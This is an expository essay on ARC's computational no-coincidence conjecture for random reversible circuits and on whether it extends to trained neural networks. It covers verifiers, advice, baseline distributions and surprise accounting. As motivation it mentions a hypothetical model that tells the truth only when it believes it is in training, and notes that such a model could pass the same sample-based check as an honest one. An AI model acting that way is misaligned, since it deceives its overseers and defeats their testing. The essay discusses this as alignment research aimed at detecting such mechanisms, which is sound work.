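# Whether an explanation conjecture for random circuits carries over to trained neural networks

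## The conjecture about random circuits and the idea of an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that studies the inner workings of neural networks, the programs behind modern AI. Its researchers conjecture that when a circuit has a property far too improbable to be due to chance, something in the circuit's structure accounts for it, and a short string can describe that structure to a computer. The conjecture is about Boolean circuits, and it judges what is improbable by comparison with randomly built ones. But ARC wants to explain trained neural networks, which are not built at random. If improbable behavior in circuits always has an explanation, is the same true of trained networks?

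In a Boolean circuit, wires carry bits, and each gate replaces the bits on a few wires according to a fixed rule. A gate is reversible if different inputs always give different outputs, so that it can be run backwards. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible, but AND is not, because three different pairs of bits all give 0. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) defines a reversible circuit as one in which every gate permutes the possible values of a few wires. The whole circuit therefore permutes its possible inputs and never sends two of them to the same output.

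A neural network computes with real numbers. The simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron, multiplies the input by a matrix, applies a simple function such as max(z, 0) to each coordinate of the result, multiplies by the next matrix, and so on through the layers (Hilton 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*). The entries of the matrices are the network's weights. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Training ends at one of an enormous number of possible settings of the weights.

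### Gowers's principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, asks how people can be almost certain of things that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal, which means that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion about as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody can even rule out that all the digits are 0s and 1s from some point on. Gowers still believes that π is normal, because a bias in the digits would need a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. His argument rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason.

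The reason for an apparent coincidence is sometimes hard to find. For example, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number because it can be written as a series whose first two terms, 640,320^3 and 744, are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are all extremely small.

A reason in Gowers's sense need not be a rigorous proof. He does restrict the principle to statements that are sufficiently natural, roughly those that can be formulated without arbitrary constants. A statement about one particular circuit with thousands of gates is far from natural in this sense, because describing the circuit takes a long list of arbitrary choices. ARC therefore needs another way to tell an outrageous coincidence from ordinary luck. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, writes that the hope is to use the complexity of the statement in place of mathematical taste. For example, ten bits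 can single out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each possibility has a 1% chance of showing some oddity, about ten of them will show it, and no reason is needed. A reason becomes necessary when the oddity is so improbable that we should expect no cases of it among all the possibilities.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC formulated its version in 2023 and published it two years later. The setting in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* is a reversible circuit C with 3n wires, which maps strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. The circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. (ARC arrived at this odd-looking property after rejecting simpler ones, such as "always outputs 1".) The no-coincidence conjecture is that there exists a verifier V, an algorithm that reads a circuit C and a string of advice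 π, runs in polynomial time, and accepts or rejects, such that:

- for every circuit C that has P, there is some advice π, of length polynomial in the size of C, with which V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no advice with which V accepts.

Each clause is trivial to satisfy alone, since a verifier that accepts everything satisfies the first and one that rejects everything satisfies the second. Satisfying both with a single V is difficult because V must recognize every kind of structure that could produce P, yet find no such structure in nearly all random circuits.

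ARC proposes defining a random circuit as one with n^2 layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three wires. In each layer, wires are assigned to gates at random, and each gate applies a randomly chosen one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of the eight three-bit strings. ARC doubts that the details matter much as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its inputs well. It also suspects that the advice never needs to be much longer than the circuit's own description.

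The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* uses a slightly weaker form of the conjecture, in which the second clause covers only random circuits that lack P. Hilton considers the two forms equivalent if hardly any random circuits have P. If that were not the case, Hilton adds, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence and ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture.

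### How improbable the property is

The estimate treats a random reversible circuit as a truly random permutation of all 2^(3n) strings, a stand-in that rests on a separate conjecture about the pseudorandomness of such circuits. An input that ends in n zeros still has 2n free bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs. For each of them, the output ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). One therefore expects 2^(2n) × 2^(−n) = 2^n "hits", and P requires that there be none at all. If the inputs behave roughly independently, the probability of this is

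(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 3, the circuit has nine wires, and 64 inputs end in 000. Each has a one-in-eight chance of giving an output that also ends in 000, so the expected number of such outputs is eight. The chance of getting none is (7/8)^64, or about 1 in 5,000. (The approximation e^(−8) gives 1 in 3,000, which is the right order of magnitude.) That is unusual but not outrageous. At n = 10, the chance is about 1 in 10^445.

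Even that chance is not small enough by Hilton's standard, because ARC's recipe allows more than 10^4,600 different circuits at n = 10, and some could have P by luck. But as n grows, the chance shrinks doubly exponentially, while the number of circuits grows much more slowly. The conjecture is about n large enough that luck alone should not give even one of the possible circuits P. At n = 20, for example, the chance is about 1 in 10^455,000, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits.

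Circuits with P do exist at every size. The Alignment Research Center's example puts a NOT gate on each wire and does nothing else. Any input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n ones, so P holds. The advice could be a note that each of the last n wires passes through one NOT gate, and a verifier could check the note by reading the circuit once, without running it on any input. One such wire among the last n would be enough. The estimate of e^(−2^n) fails here because it is calculated as if the circuit had no pattern.

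The conjecture is, in effect, that every failure of the estimate is like this one, though usually less obvious. A little direct evidence supports it. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that researchers drew small reversible circuits at random from those that have P, and in each case they could see the structure responsible by looking at the circuit. But small circuits have little room for subtle structure, and for large ones ARC relies mostly on the same intuition as Gowers.

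### An explanation is weaker than a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses "explanation" to mean a formal account of the structure behind a behavior. The advice string encodes this account for the verifier. The account need not be a proof that the circuit has P, as a second example from ARC shows.

Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Whether an output ends in n zeros then depends only on the scrambled wires. When the input ends in n zeros, those wires have only n free bits, so there are 2^n cases to consider instead of 2^(2n). Each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The expected number of such outputs is one, and the chance of none is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^n) ≈ 1/e. So about 37% of these circuits have P, and they differ from the rest only by chance. Since V must accept every circuit that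 has P, a note that the first n wires are idle has to be enough to make it accept. But the same note is true of the other 63%, so V will accept those too.

The conjecture permits this because V may accept circuits that lack P, so long as they make up a small enough share of random circuits, and circuits with n idle wires are very rare. The advice has to show that the circuit is unusual in a way that makes P believable. If the second clause required V to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false.

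ARC had been working on this weaker kind of argument for some time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a "heuristic estimator" analogous to the verifier in a proof system. The verifier gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a complete proof or disproof, while the estimator always outputs a best guess and revises it as further arguments come in. The estimator's basic step is to presume that two events are independent, and so multiply their probabilities, when it has no information about how they are related.

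Their examples include SHA-256, a standard function that turns data into a 256-bit string. Nobody can calculate exactly whether any 256-bit input gives all zeros. But if we treat the inputs to each internal operation as independent, every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input has a 2^(−256) chance of giving all zeros. The chance that at least one input does is then about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, by the same arithmetic as for the circuit with idle wires.

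Such a guess can be badly wrong. The presumption of independence suggests that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 2, which mathematicians believe. It suggests the same for x and x + 1, but that guess must be revised once one notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues argue that this openness to revision also makes heuristic arguments much easier to find than proofs, because a heuristic argument has to account only for the correlations noticed so far, whereas a proof must rule out all the unnoticed ones as well. They did not have a working estimator. They listed six properties that a reasonable one should have, and knew of no estimator with all six.

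The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not expect a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture. It thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because no proof could rule out the tiny possibility that some circuit has P by chance. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that very likely works.

### Why ARC wants explanations of trained networks

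A trained network is also surprising, because its loss on the training set is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC wants to know which structural features of the network cause this. It believes there is an answer because of the general idea behind the conjecture, that surprising mathematical structure always has an explanation.

This puts the Alignment Research Center (ARC) close to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks work internally. Researchers in that field usually look for explanations that people can understand. ARC does not require this, because it thinks it unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. Its explanations are meant for an algorithm, which might use them to flag an output produced by an unusual mechanism or to estimate the probability of a failure too rare to show up in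 tests. ARC also wants an explanation to cover all of the network's performance on its training set, whereas interpretability researchers often explain only parts of it. Requiring a full explanation rules out some convenient assumptions, for instance that each concept in a network corresponds to a direction in the space of its activations (the intermediate values it computes).

Paul Christiano (2026) wrote *Returning to ARC* on his return as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He notes that a language model may solve a surprisingly large share, even most, of the math problems drawn at random from some simple distribution, but nobody can predict its success rate by analyzing its weights without running it. Because nobody knows why the model works, nobody can tell what change in its inputs would make it fail. Christiano's example is a model that tells the truth only when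 it believes it is in training. ARC plans to explain why a model does well on its training data, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train against the prediction. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that the main advantage over ordinary testing is that one could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe without ever having seen it cause one.

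Christiano distinguishes two assumptions in this plan. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation of a network's behavior is not much harder than finding the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats the no-coincidence conjecture as a test of the first assumption. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in this sense and move to a different line of research.

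## What the conjecture would and would not settle about a trained network

Under the no-coincidence conjecture, the verifier V must accept every circuit that has P, given suitable advice, and must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The first requirement applies however the circuit was produced, so if someone trained a reversible circuit until it had P, the conjecture would imply that some advice makes V accept it. For large n, any circuit with P that anyone sees will almost certainly have been designed or found by search, because the chance of drawing one at random is negligible.

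The fact that trained circuits are not random is no objection to the conjecture, which uses "random" only to set the standard for what is typical. The difficulties lie in what we can conclude from V's acceptance, in the property itself, and in how little the conjecture requires of the advice.

### What acceptance is worth for a trained circuit

Suppose V accepts a circuit when given some advice, and we don't know whether the circuit has P. If we had drawn the circuit at random, its acceptance would be surprising, because at most 1% of random circuits have any advice that makes V accept. The conjecture gives no such bound for circuits produced by training. Trained circuits are a tiny share of all circuits, so V could accept every one of them, whether or not they have P, and still reject 99% of random circuits. For example, V might count how often each type of gate occurs and accept any circuit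 whose counts are far from typical for a random circuit. Training could easily produce such counts in circuits that lack P.

The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. Instead of rejecting 99% of the random circuits that lack P, V rejects all but a fraction ε of them, where ε can be any number above zero. The assumption is, roughly, that a translation between problems used in the proof does not always produce circuits that V accepts by mistake. Hilton found the stronger version plausible but did not see why the assumption should be true.

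Even this would not cover trained networks. Selection narrows many possible circuits or weight settings to one, and each halving of the candidates counts as one bit. A search that tries a million random circuits and keeps the best applies about 20 bits of selection. Its result may belong to a type that makes up only a millionth of random circuits, so ε would have to be below one in a million for the guarantee to cover it. Gradient descent applies far more selection than that. The post's upper bound on V's running time grows exponentially in 1/ε, so the bound becomes useless long before ε is small enough.

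### From an exact property to a low average

P is false if even one of the 2^(2n) eligible inputs is a hit. But loss is an average, so a network can have low loss while making many bad predictions.

Property P and low loss also differ in how improbable they are. For large n, we should not expect even one circuit to have P by chance, but we should sometimes expect some settings of a network's weights to reach low loss by chance. Suppose a network with a million 16-bit weights, and so 2^16,000,000 possible settings, must learn ten million yes-or-no labels chosen by coin toss. If each setting labeled the examples as if at random, its chance of getting them all right would be 2^(−10,000,000), so we should expect about 2^6,000,000 settings to succeed. By Hilton's standard, such a success needs no explanation, even though it would be hard to find by search. With a hundred million labels, we should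 not expect even one setting to succeed by chance, so a network that got them all right would call for an explanation. Whether low loss is an outrageous coincidence therefore depends on how much data there is compared with the size of the network.

The conjecture is also about random reversible circuits rather than neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) calls these circuits a "nice toy model" and proposes a version for neural networks. The networks have n inputs, n outputs, layers of width n and a depth proportional to log n. Their weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, and between layers they apply tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The property is that none of the 2^n inputs made up entirely of −1s and 1s gives an output whose coordinates are all negative. The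 rest of the conjecture is unchanged. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether it is true. They justify using these networks with a theorem about when random networks behave like random functions.

But as stated, their property does not seem to be rare. Each output coordinate of such a random network is negative with probability 1/2, so a given input has a 2^(−n) chance of an all-negative output. With 2^n inputs, the expected number of such outputs is one. If the inputs behave roughly independently, about 37% of random networks have no all-negative output, just as about 37% of the circuits with n idle wires have P. V would have to accept all of these networks, so it could not reject 99% of random networks. An easy repair is to look only at the first n/2 output coordinates. The expected number of inputs that make all of these coordinates negative is then 2^(n/2), and the chance that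 there are none is about e^(−2^(n/2)).

With this repair, the conjecture is about a familiar kind of network. But it still concerns an exact property and implies nothing about how often V accepts trained networks that lack that property.

### What the conjecture leaves open about the advice

If the conjecture is true, suitable advice exists, but there may still be no practical way to find it. Trying every possible string until V accepts could take 2^1,000 attempts for advice of only 1,000 bits, and the conjecture does not guarantee a better method. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that merely knowing that an explanation exists is not very useful. ARC separately argues that the search for a network can also find its explanation, but the no-coincidence conjecture neither includes that argument nor implies its conclusion.

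The advice may also be far too long, because a polynomial bound allows its length to grow as the square of the circuit's size, or as the tenth power. For a network with a trillion weights, the square is 10^24 symbols, a trillion times the size of the network. ARC's more recent work therefore limits advice to roughly the size of the network.

ARC had already seen how much can depend on such limits. Before it turned to circuits, it tried a no-coincidence statement about graphs. The graphs have three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with a probability of about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, that probability is 1 in 100, and the expected number of triangles is a million. A graph with far more than ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence. If V may use any polynomial amount of time, it can count the triangles without advice, so the statement is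 nontrivial only if V must finish in time proportional to the number of links. ARC found that this stricter version is true, but for a fairly uninteresting reason, because the setting was not rich enough.

The circuit conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that some verifier might satisfy it using advice that can't naturally be read as a description of the circuit's structure. ARC says it wants a verifier that evaluates structural explanations, and that the formal statement captures this imperfectly. It thinks that an uninteresting reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than to make it false.

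### A version for transformers

In the comments on ARC's post, a reader urged ARC to show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, and sketched what that result might be for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Suppose that some computable process generates random text that is much more predictable than a uniformly random string of tokens (words or pieces of words). The property is that a transformer has low average loss when it predicts this text. There should then be a deterministic polynomial-time verifier that accepts every transformer with this property when given some advice of polynomial length. For 99% of random transformers, no advice should make the verifier accept.

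The reader argued that V could not work by ignoring the advice and testing the transformer on a few texts, because the property is only about the average. A good transformer might do badly on the texts that V uses, and V would then wrongly reject it.

But V can use the advice. Suppose the advice is a sample text, and V runs the transformer on that text and accepts if the loss is low. If a transformer's average loss is low, its loss on at least one text is no higher than that average, so every good transformer has advice that makes V accept.

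If a random transformer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives every token the same probability, its loss is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits per token, on any text. If its random weights are small enough, its predictions will be nearly uniform on every text, so no text will bring the loss down to the level of a good model. V then rejects all advice, as the second clause requires. So the sketch may well be true, but its truth would not depend on anyone explaining anything, because the advice is just a test that the network passes.

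This trick needs a change if random transformers make confident predictions. The advice could then be any text to which the transformer gives a high probability, and V would accept networks that have learned nothing. The advice could instead be the random seed from which the process generated the text, and V could regenerate the text itself if the process runs quickly enough. Suppose the process can produce 2^500 different texts of 100 tokens. A transformer can have a loss below five bits per token on at most 2^500 texts of that length, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. There are about 2^1,560 possible texts of that length. If the texts that a random transformer predicts this well are unrelated to the process, the expected number that the process can also produce is at most about 2^(−560). So V would again reject nearly all random transformers.

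The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recounts that a similar loophole led it to drop its first version of the conjecture. That version concerned circuits with a single output bit and the property of always outputting 1. V could run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if it got 1 every time, without any advice. Also, under some of the most natural ways of drawing random circuits, most deep circuits compute a constant function, so always outputting 1 is not surprising. ARC next considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. This solved the problem with sampling but not the one with constant functions, so ARC moved to reversible circuits.

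P is hard to verify by sampling because hits, any one of which would disprove it, are rare even in ordinary circuits. In a typical random circuit, about one in 2^n of the eligible inputs is a hit. For n = 100, that is one in 10^30, so no feasible sample will distinguish a circuit with P from one without it. Letting the advice choose the inputs does not help either, because no short list of inputs can show that P is true. The trick works for low average loss because a short list of texts can be good evidence that a network has that property. ARC does not rule out a cleverer sampling-based verifier for P, and would want to revise the conjecture again if someone found one.

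For ARC's purposes, it matters if the advice is only a list of texts. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. One example is Christiano's model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. It could have the same loss on training texts as an honest model, in which case V would accept both with the same advice.

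The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes sampling as inductive because it shows that there is some reason for a network's average output without revealing anything about that reason. ARC's newer principle therefore calls for mechanistic estimators, which must deduce the average from the network's structure. An early draft of the principle had a loophole because the advice given to the estimator could contain the answer.

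One could also choose a property closer to P, namely that a network never does some particular thing. This would suit safety better than average loss, because a sample of ordinary inputs cannot establish that a model never causes a catastrophe if catastrophes are rare enough. But training to reduce an average does not ensure that the network has any such exact property, and if it lacks the property, there is no coincidence to explain.

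### What would follow if the conjecture were false

Like ARC, Dunbar and Aaronson treat the truth or falsity of the conjecture as evidence about AI models. If it is true and an accurate verifier exists, they see evidence that rare behaviors produce detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, they see evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models.

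If the conjecture is false, it does not follow that inscrutable circuits are common, or that trained networks contain any. It would mean only that every polynomial-time verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits also rejects some circuits that have P, whatever advice of polynomial length it is given. A single family of such circuits, with members of ever larger size, would be enough to make the conjecture false. These circuits could be a vanishing fraction of those with P. They could also be circuits that only deliberate construction would produce, and gradient descent might be unable to reach anything similar.

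Still, a refutation could reasonably lower one's confidence in ARC's general intuition about surprising structure. The conjecture applies that intuition in a clean setting, and if the intuition fails there, it is less trustworthy elsewhere.

If the conjecture were false, the implications for trained networks would depend on the counterexample. If someone deliberately scrambled a circuit with P until no verifier could find the reason for P, that would matter for trained networks only if training could do something similar. It would be much worse for ARC if large circuits drawn at random from those with P turned out to have no visible structure, because then nobody would have hidden it. ARC's experiment with circuits drawn this way was mildly reassuring, but it covered only small ones.

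The conjecture is unlikely to be easy to refute mathematically. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever proposed solutions to a problem are easy to check, there is also a short proof if no solution exists. Every circuit with P would then have a short proof that no input is a hit, V could check that proof, and the conjecture would hold. As *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* points out, a refutation would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP (where P is a class of problems, not the property of circuits). The post's author is nevertheless inclined to think the conjecture is false.

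A proof is no more likely, so more realistic evidence would be a specific verifier that nobody manages to defeat, or a specific family of circuits with P that nobody manages to explain. To judge what those circuits imply about trained networks, it would help to know how they were obtained.

### Explanatory optimism

Mechanistic interpretability rests on a related assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the principle of explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligence, provided that its explanatory knowledge falls within a certain complexity class. The weak form replaces "everything" with "most". They don't define the complexity class or give arguments for the principle, but they do argue that interpretability research cannot succeed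 unless some version of it is true. They worry that networks may rely on "alien concepts", which affect a network's behavior but which people cannot understand even with good explanations and tools.

The no-coincidence conjecture does not imply this principle, because V might need advice as long as the circuit itself, in a formal language that no person could follow. ARC would accept such advice. The principle does not imply the conjecture either, because people might be able to understand every network that training produces even if no verifier worked for some specially constructed family of circuits.

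The two beliefs also have different grounds. ARC expects an explanation for any circuit that has P because P is so unlikely to arise by chance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the world has regularities, that training data inherit them, and that a network that does well on unseen data must have captured some of them in its internal structure. Their argument is about networks that generalize, so it comes closer to the networks ARC cares about. But it does not cover a network that has only memorized its data, and it does not show that people could understand the structure a network has learned.

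Ayonrinde and Jaburi also offer a definition that would close the loophole in the transformer version. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reproduces the network's intermediate activations at each layer, not only its outputs. A list of sample texts fails this test because it doesn't describe the steps between input and output. But a copy of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to be a compression that helps people understand. ARC's limit on advice allows a full copy of the weights, so ARC has to judge an explanation by what an algorithm can do with it.

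## Which distribution takes the place of "random"

In the no-coincidence conjecture, a property is improbable if random circuits rarely have it. For a trained network, we have to choose which distribution to compare it with. One option is the random initialization, the distribution of the network's weights before training. Another starts from the same distribution but adjusts for how much searching the training did. The most ambitious option is to look for a separate distribution for each network, under which its trained weights are a typical sample. The choice determines which facts about a network are expected and which need an explanation.

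### Random initialization

The estimate for reversible circuits multiplied together one probability for each input. That works only if a random circuit's outputs on different inputs are roughly independent, so any distribution that replaces random circuits must have the same property. Dunbar and Aaronson worked out when randomly initialized networks have it.

Dunbar and Aaronson's result covers the networks of their conjecture, except that the activation function σ, which is applied between layers, need not be tanh. The input is a list of n numbers whose squares average 1, such as a string of −1s and 1s. They choose the variance of the weights so that the values neither grow nor shrink from layer to layer. In a wide network, the values that two inputs produce at the same neuron are then close to a pair of standard normal variables, so only their correlation k remains to be tracked.

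For two strings of −1s and 1s, k starts out as the share of coordinates on which they agree minus the share on which they differ. The first layer leaves it unchanged. Each later layer turns k into

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where E means the average, z is a standard normal variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation k.

Two strings that agree on 75% of their coordinates have correlation k = 0.5. If σ is ReLU, the function max(z, 0), one application of C raises the correlation to about 0.61 and a second raises it to about 0.68. After ten applications it is 0.90, and the network gives nearly the same output for two quite different inputs. Inputs that start with no correlation have a correlation of 0.32 after one application. The correlation rises because ReLU is never negative. Its average value is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, whatever the input, and this shared part pushes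 every correlation up.

If we subtract 1/√(2π) from ReLU so that its average is zero, the correlation falls instead, from 0.5 to about 0.43 after one step, 0.36 after two, and about 0.05 after ten.

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that this is the general rule. They write C(k) as a sum of powers of k with nonnegative coefficients that sum to 1. If σ is not a straight line, applying C repeatedly brings every correlation strictly between −1 and 1 to the same fixed point. That fixed point is zero exactly when C(0) = E[σ(z)]² / E[σ(z)²] is zero. So the outputs of a deep, wide random network become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh qualifies because it is nonlinear and odd. For the shifted ReLU, each layer eventually multiplies the correlation by about 0.73, so the correlation decays exponentially with depth.

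The theorem excludes pairs of inputs that are multiples of each other. For example, a tanh network without biases always gives exactly opposite outputs for x and −x, and the input set in Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture contains both. This restriction matters little because we can keep just one string from each pair.

Ordinary ReLU networks fail the test badly. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, used wide random ReLU networks to sort strings of n bits into two classes, and asked how many bits one has to flip to change a string's class. They proved that the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) flips away. If one flips bits at random, the number needed grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in their simulations. For n = 1,000, this means at least about five flips to reach the nearest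 string in the other class, and over 300 if the flips are random. For a function chosen uniformly from all possible ones, the corresponding numbers are one and two.

If a random network gives almost the same output for every input, then either nearly all inputs produce an all-negative output or nearly none do, and the second case is far more common. Dunbar and Aaronson's property, that no input gives an all-negative output, would then hold for most random networks instead of being rare, and nobody would need to explain it. ARC gave up on ordinary Boolean circuits because of the same problem.

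Zero-mean activation functions avoid this, but only in very wide networks. Finite width adds a correction of order 1/n. The width must grow exponentially with the depth for this correction to shrink as fast as the correlations, which fits Dunbar and Aaronson's use of only about log n layers in their conjecture. Even then, they establish only that the dependence between outputs is polynomially small, whereas it is exponentially small for random reversible circuits of polynomial size. They say a network may need exponentially large width to match the circuits.

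An error of order 1/n matters because ARC's argument requires the property to be so rare that not even one network should have it by chance, rather than merely uncommon. The estimated probability of the repaired property, which concerns only half of the output coordinates, was e^(−2^(n/2)). For n = 100, that probability has hundreds of trillions of zeros after the decimal point, and a possible error of one in a hundred is far larger.

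These results are about untrained networks, but a trained network can also be compared with the random initialization, as the Alignment Research Center does when it calls low loss surprising. Some properties of trained networks will be ordinary by that comparison. In experiments on a standard collection of handwritten digits, De Palma and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest differently classified input grew with n in the same way after training as before it. A trained network's tendency to treat similar inputs alike would therefore need no special explanation if the baseline is random ReLU networks, although it would be very surprising if the baseline were a uniformly random function.

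The larger problem is that this comparison doesn't account for the search. If someone draws a million random networks and keeps the best one, that network is one in a million, but there may be nothing in it to explain.

### Random weights plus selection

Hilton's standard for an outrageous coincidence allows for search. If a search applied n bits of selection, there should be a reason for any property of its result that is much rarer than 2^(−n), but luck is enough to explain a property no rarer than that.

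The earlier example of labels chosen by coin toss works the same way with a much smaller network, whose weights take up 800 bits and so have 2^800 possible settings. If a typical network can only guess at 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes, each setting matches all of them with probability 2^(−1,000). The expected number of settings that match by chance is then 2^(−200), so a perfect match needs an explanation. With 500 outcomes, the expected number is 2^300, and a long enough search would explain a perfect match.

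The rule also covers imperfect networks, which matters because a network with low loss usually still makes some errors. By luck alone, about 2^38 of the 2^800 settings should get at least 960 of the 1,000 outcomes right, and the best setting should get about 97% right. An accuracy of 95% would therefore not rule out luck.

A search over 800 bits of weights can apply at most 800 bits of selection, but a real search may apply far less. Trying a million random settings applies about 20 bits, and the best of them should match roughly 304 of the 500 outcomes. If a search tried only a million settings and found one that matches all 500, luck would be a poor explanation, because the search had almost no chance of hitting a lucky setting even though enormous numbers of them exist.

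It is much less clear how many bits to assign to gradient descent. The number of steps is a poor measure, because each step uses the errors on many examples to adjust all the weights at once. Ten thousand steps might find a network that random guessing would need 2^500 attempts to find. Measuring the selection by its result, as the share of random settings that do equally well, doesn't work either, because the selection would then always equal the rarity of what it found, and nothing would ever need a reason. The safe choice is the number of bits in the weights. This overstates the selection, so the rule will sometimes not require a reason where there is one.

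The count of bits of selection also depends on the starting distribution. The figure of 2^(−1,000) assumes that a typical network's answers to the 1,000 questions are independent, which is not true of a deep ReLU network. If the 1,000 inputs are similar pictures and the right answer is always yes, a random network has a fair chance of getting them all right. So anyone who counts bits of selection still needs a result like Dunbar and Aaronson's to know how surprising the outcome was.

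ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies similar bookkeeping to individual explanations. It scores an explanation by the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts, in bits, the features the explanation points to without giving a reason for them. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is given those features, and a good explanation has a low total.

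The worked example is a Boolean circuit that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. Its two halves each have seven AND and OR gates and read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. Some of the wires have NOT gates. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each counts as one bit and the total is 256 bits.

The final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits, and the total falls to 107.25. The NOT gates in one half also follow a fixed pattern relative to those in the other, which makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits, and the total falls only to 107.17. Finally, wherever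 one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Describing this takes seven more bits. Together with the NOT gate pattern, it makes one half the exact negation of the other, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. No surprise is left, and the total is 23 bits.

ARC proposes to compare this total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For the 800-bit network, this test gives the same result as Hilton's rule. Matching 500 outcomes leaves 500 bits of surprise, and a search that applied 500 bits of selection accounts for all of them. Matching 1,000 outcomes leaves at least 200 bits unaccounted for, because the search can apply at most 800. Under the same test, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of memorized facts if no other explanation has a lower total.

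Surprise accounting still requires choosing a baseline. Noticing the OR gate adds only one bit of surprise because the example assumes that every gate is an AND or an OR, with equal probability. If the final gate had been equally likely to be any of the 16 functions of two bits, noticing it would add four bits. Hilton acknowledges that this choice of "reference class" is somewhat arbitrary, and that ARC has not found a way around it.

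### Advice about a lucky network

A search can also produce a network whose behavior has a cause that no advice can demonstrate. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center imagines a training procedure that tries random networks until it finds one whose average output is much higher than a full understanding of its structure would suggest. Suppose each network answers yes or no to 10,000 inputs as if by tossing coins. The share of yes answers has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the best of a million networks will answer yes about 52.4% of the time, and nothing in its weights accounts for the extra 2.4 points.

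Now suppose that an explainer, an algorithm that observes the training and writes the advice, observes that this search selected the network because it was lucky. The explainer has no short way to prove this to the estimator that reads the advice, so the estimator would have to accept the claim without proof.

ARC is comfortable with this, partly because it wants estimates that are accurate on average over the randomness of training, and that guarantee does not require anyone to check the advice. It generally thinks advice should include oddities that training selected for and leave out those that arose by accident.

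Under the no-coincidence conjecture, V cannot accept a circuit just because its advice includes a claim that someone chose it for having P. The same claim could be attached to any circuit, so V would no longer reject 99% of random ones. V doesn't need such claims, because at large n no search should be able to find a circuit that has P by luck. The advice has to include a report of lucky results only when a search can find them, which is often the case with low loss.

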